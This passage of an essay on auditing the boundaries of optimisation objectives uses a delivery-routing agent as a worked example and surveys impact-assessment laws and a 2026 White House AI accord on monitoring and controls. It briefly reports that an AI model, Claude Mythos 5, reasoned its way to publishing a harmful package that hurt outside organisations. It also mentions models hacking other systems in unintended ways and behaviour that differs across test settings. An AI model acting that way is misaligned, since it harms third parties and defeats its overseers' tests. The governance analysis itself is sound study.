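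Moumni and colleagues turned their findings into eight checks, each of which takes less than a day. For example, an auditor feeds in a known distance and confirms that the detour term falls within its stated range, or leaves one rejected car waiting and confirms that the counter rises by exactly one. Because the checks were based on five defects the team had already found, catching those defects isn't evidence that the checks work. But when the team later rebuilt the simulation, three of the checks exposed two new defects. In one, cars that had finished charging never left, and the stations stayed full through 585 consecutive records. The team noticed this only when it compared the program's records with measurements taken directly from the simulator.

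Ordinary engineering inspection found three more defects in the same rebuild, all of which the checklist had missed. One caused the software to run three traffic periods when the instructions specified one. All of this evidence comes from one project, and nobody has yet tried the checks on independent software. The checks also test only whether the code matches the intended objective, not whether the objective is right. A charging program could pass all eight while overloading the local electricity grid, an effect the study didn't measure.

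### Assessments required by law

Laws on impact assessment make organisations consider other people, but each law has its own boundary. Under Article 35 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that plans a high-risk use of personal data must assess the risks to the people whose data it uses. The delivery firm has data on its customers and drivers but perhaps none on the people asleep along the route, so it could complete the assessment without mentioning them. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers more people. It requires an assessment that lists the groups likely to be affected, but only certain users of high-risk systems have to complete one, such as public bodies and lenders that score people's credit.

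California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, leaves more to the companies. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on them to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The approach makes sense when companies hold most of the expertise, and the law is partly meant to produce evidence for later policy. It also means that the company is the first to define what counts as a risk.

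SB 53 also contains something like a cut-off rule. As passed, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This is a reasonable way to focus on disasters, but harm spread thinly over many streets and nights would never reach the threshold, however large the total.

AI companies sometimes voluntarily publish details of their training rewards. Anthropic's account of how it trained Claude Mythos 5 contains the kind of information a boundary audit needs, but it came out after the model had harmed outside organisations and covers only a few features of the training, not everything the rewards measured.

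### What the White House accord asks of auditors

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive the findings and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

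The White House later said that the companies would hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 4 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so the auditors may start work a month before there are any standards to check against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The commitments are voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the government announced no way of enforcing them.

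None of these accounts mentions training objectives. An auditor might examine them anyway, because it would be hard to assess controls on alignment during training without knowing what the training rewards. But a company could read "alignment" to mean only that a model does what its developer wants, which Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment. The risks named in the accord are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Under one commitment, which directly protects third parties, companies should ensure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. But harms like those a routing program causes residents seem to fall outside the auditors' task.

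### A boundary audit in seven steps

The procedure proposed below combines the LCA checks with parts of the AI instruments. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. List what the objective reads, and test that the software really reads it.
2. List everyone the system affects, using sources the operator doesn't control.
3. Make a rough estimate of each excluded cost from outside data.
4. Repeat the estimate for the behaviour that optimisation leads to.
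5. Add each excluded cost to the objective and see whether the chosen behaviour changes.
6. Record who approved each exclusion and why.
7. Set a date for the next review, and events that would bring it forward.

For the delivery firm, the first step produces a short list, because G covers only delivery times and running costs. The auditor can test it by giving the agent two identical routes, making one ten minutes slower, and checking that the score changes by the right amount.

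An auditor could compile the second list from a map of addresses, the town's accident records and a few evenings of interviews, and Ulrich's twelve questions could help with the interviews. It would include residents, schoolchildren, commuters, people in neighbouring streets and the taxpayers who pay for road repairs.

The third step borrows from hybrid LCA, which fills gaps with industry averages. Suppose studies of other towns suggest a daily cost to residents of between 40x² and 120x², where x is again the share of trips through residential streets. The auditor doesn't know the true figure, 80x². The table, which also covers the fourth and fifth steps, starts from the old routes (x = 0.01) and then takes the optimised ones (x = 1).

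| Residents' cost | At x = 0.01, as a share of the firm's gain | At x = 1, as a share of the firm's gain | Best x if the objective counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40x² (low estimate) | 0.4% | 50% | 0.83 |
| 80x² (true cost) | 0.8% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 120x² (high estimate) | 1.2% | 150% | 0.36 |

An auditor who looked only at the old routes would probably approve leaving the cost out. On the optimised routes, though, even the low estimate of the cost is at least half the firm's gain, and counting it always changes the plan. Acting on either estimate would also improve the net total, to about 14 a day with the low one and about 23 with the high one, compared with 0 if the firm ignores the cost and 25 if it knows the true figure.

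The estimates can be this rough because the auditor doesn't need the exact cost. If residents bear cx² a day, the best choice is

x = 50/(20 + c),

or 1 if that is lower. The plan therefore changes only when c is above 30. If the outside studies had suggested a figure between 4 and 12, the auditor could have approved the exclusion and written down a good reason for it.

How the estimated cost rises with traffic matters more than how precise the estimate is. Suppose the only outside figure is an average from an otherwise identical town that sends three quarters of its trips through residential streets. The cost there is 45 a day, or 60 per unit of x. An auditor who assumed that every trip does the same harm would put the cost at 60x and conclude that x = 1 is still the best choice. The exclusion would look harmless even though it costs 25 a day. To avoid this error, the auditor needs figures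 for at least two levels of traffic, one light and one heavy.

The fifth step also helps the auditor decide where to stop. Here are three exclusions in turn, assuming that tyre wear costs the firm 2x a day and that the objective already counts the residents' cost in the last two rows:

| Excluded cost | Choice without it | Choice with it | Daily loss from excluding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance to residents | 1 | 0.5 | 25 |
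| Disturbance from diverted commuters | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Tyre wear | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The firm can ignore tyres. The decision about commuters is less clear, because the agent loses 6.25 a day if it allows for commuters who never come. If it has to choose between 0.5 and 0.75, allowing for them is worthwhile only if they are more than about 71% likely to divert. The auditor might reasonably leave them out for now and ask the town to count cars.

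For the sixth step, the record should name someone with the power to change G and state whether the firm left the cost out because it didn't know about it, couldn't measure it or preferred not to count it. It should also distinguish "zero" from "not estimated", which manufacturers' environmental declarations don't always do.

The review could take place after a year, or earlier if the firm changes its software or if traffic counters on the residential streets record more vans than x = 0.5 implies. The counters would also expose the trick of hiring a contractor, since they count vans regardless of who owns them. Some auditors plan to check AI agents more often. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from two American organisations that includes retesting agents every quarter.

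A language model would be much harder to audit than this routing agent. The routing agent has a single setting, x, while a coding agent can affect outsiders in thousands of ways, so the auditor would have to test a sample of them. LCA analysts can fall back on national statistics that cover every industry, but an auditor estimating the harm that coding agents do to third parties would have no comparable data.

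### Who hires the auditor

An auditor usually examines what the client asks for. Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI audits, points out that the White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement if major risks lie outside an audit's scope. Stricter standards would probably bring her company business, but her argument still holds, and the limits on LCA reviewers support it.

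A client's boundary does the most damage in the second step of the audit, because an auditor won't estimate costs to people who aren't on the list. The town, rather than the firm, could draw up that list, or residents could add to it. An LCA panel can already include interested parties, though the client still picks the chair.

The firm has no reason to commission a thorough audit, because fixing the omission would cost it 35 a day. The town could remove this conflict of interest by charging every delivery firm a fee and spending the money on auditors. Desai mentions affordability for small firms as a general problem with expensive audits, so the fee would also have to stay low.

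### When the objective is secret or the model ignores it

Even if the firm refuses to show its objective, part of the audit can go ahead, since anyone can measure noise and count vans on a public street. An auditor who can run the program can also get strong evidence of what the objective includes by giving the program many pairs of routes that take the same time and cost the same, where one route in each pair passes a school. If the program picks the school route half the time, it probably gives the children no weight. This test can detect even a weight too small to change the overall plan, but it wouldn't show why the firm left the children out.

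AI companies have stronger reasons for secrecy than a delivery firm. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that their systems are also evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. A long audit could end up describing a model that customers no longer use.

Even full access to the reward may not be enough for an audit. The routing agent searches directly for the highest score, so its objective determines what it does. A neural network is shaped by its reward during training, but the reward may play no part when the network is in use. Two networks trained on the same reward can behave differently, as the charging programs did in about one choice in six when they had different inputs. An auditor who read Mythos 5's reward would not have predicted that the model would reason its way to publishing a harmful package.

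The fourth and fifth steps should therefore use the trained system's behaviour as well as its formula. But the results of behavioural tests in one setting may not carry over to another, as Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 showed. An auditor could fairly report that the model did no harm in the settings tested, but the auditor would need records from real use to say much more.

### Publishing an omission without fixing it

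A firm could complete all seven steps, publish the results and change nothing. It would still gain 35 a day and could now describe its routing as independently audited. The White House accord partly addresses this, since the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems auditors find. But directors answer mainly to the company's owners, who may be better off if the problem remains.

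The town could instead attach a consequence to the audit's result. It might cap x at 0.5 until the firm files an audit, and keep the cap for as long as the audit shows an exclusion that costs others more than, say, 5 a day. The firm could then get the cap lifted by including the residents' cost in its objective. It would also have a new reason to understate that cost, so the town would need to choose the auditor and check the estimate against its own traffic counts.
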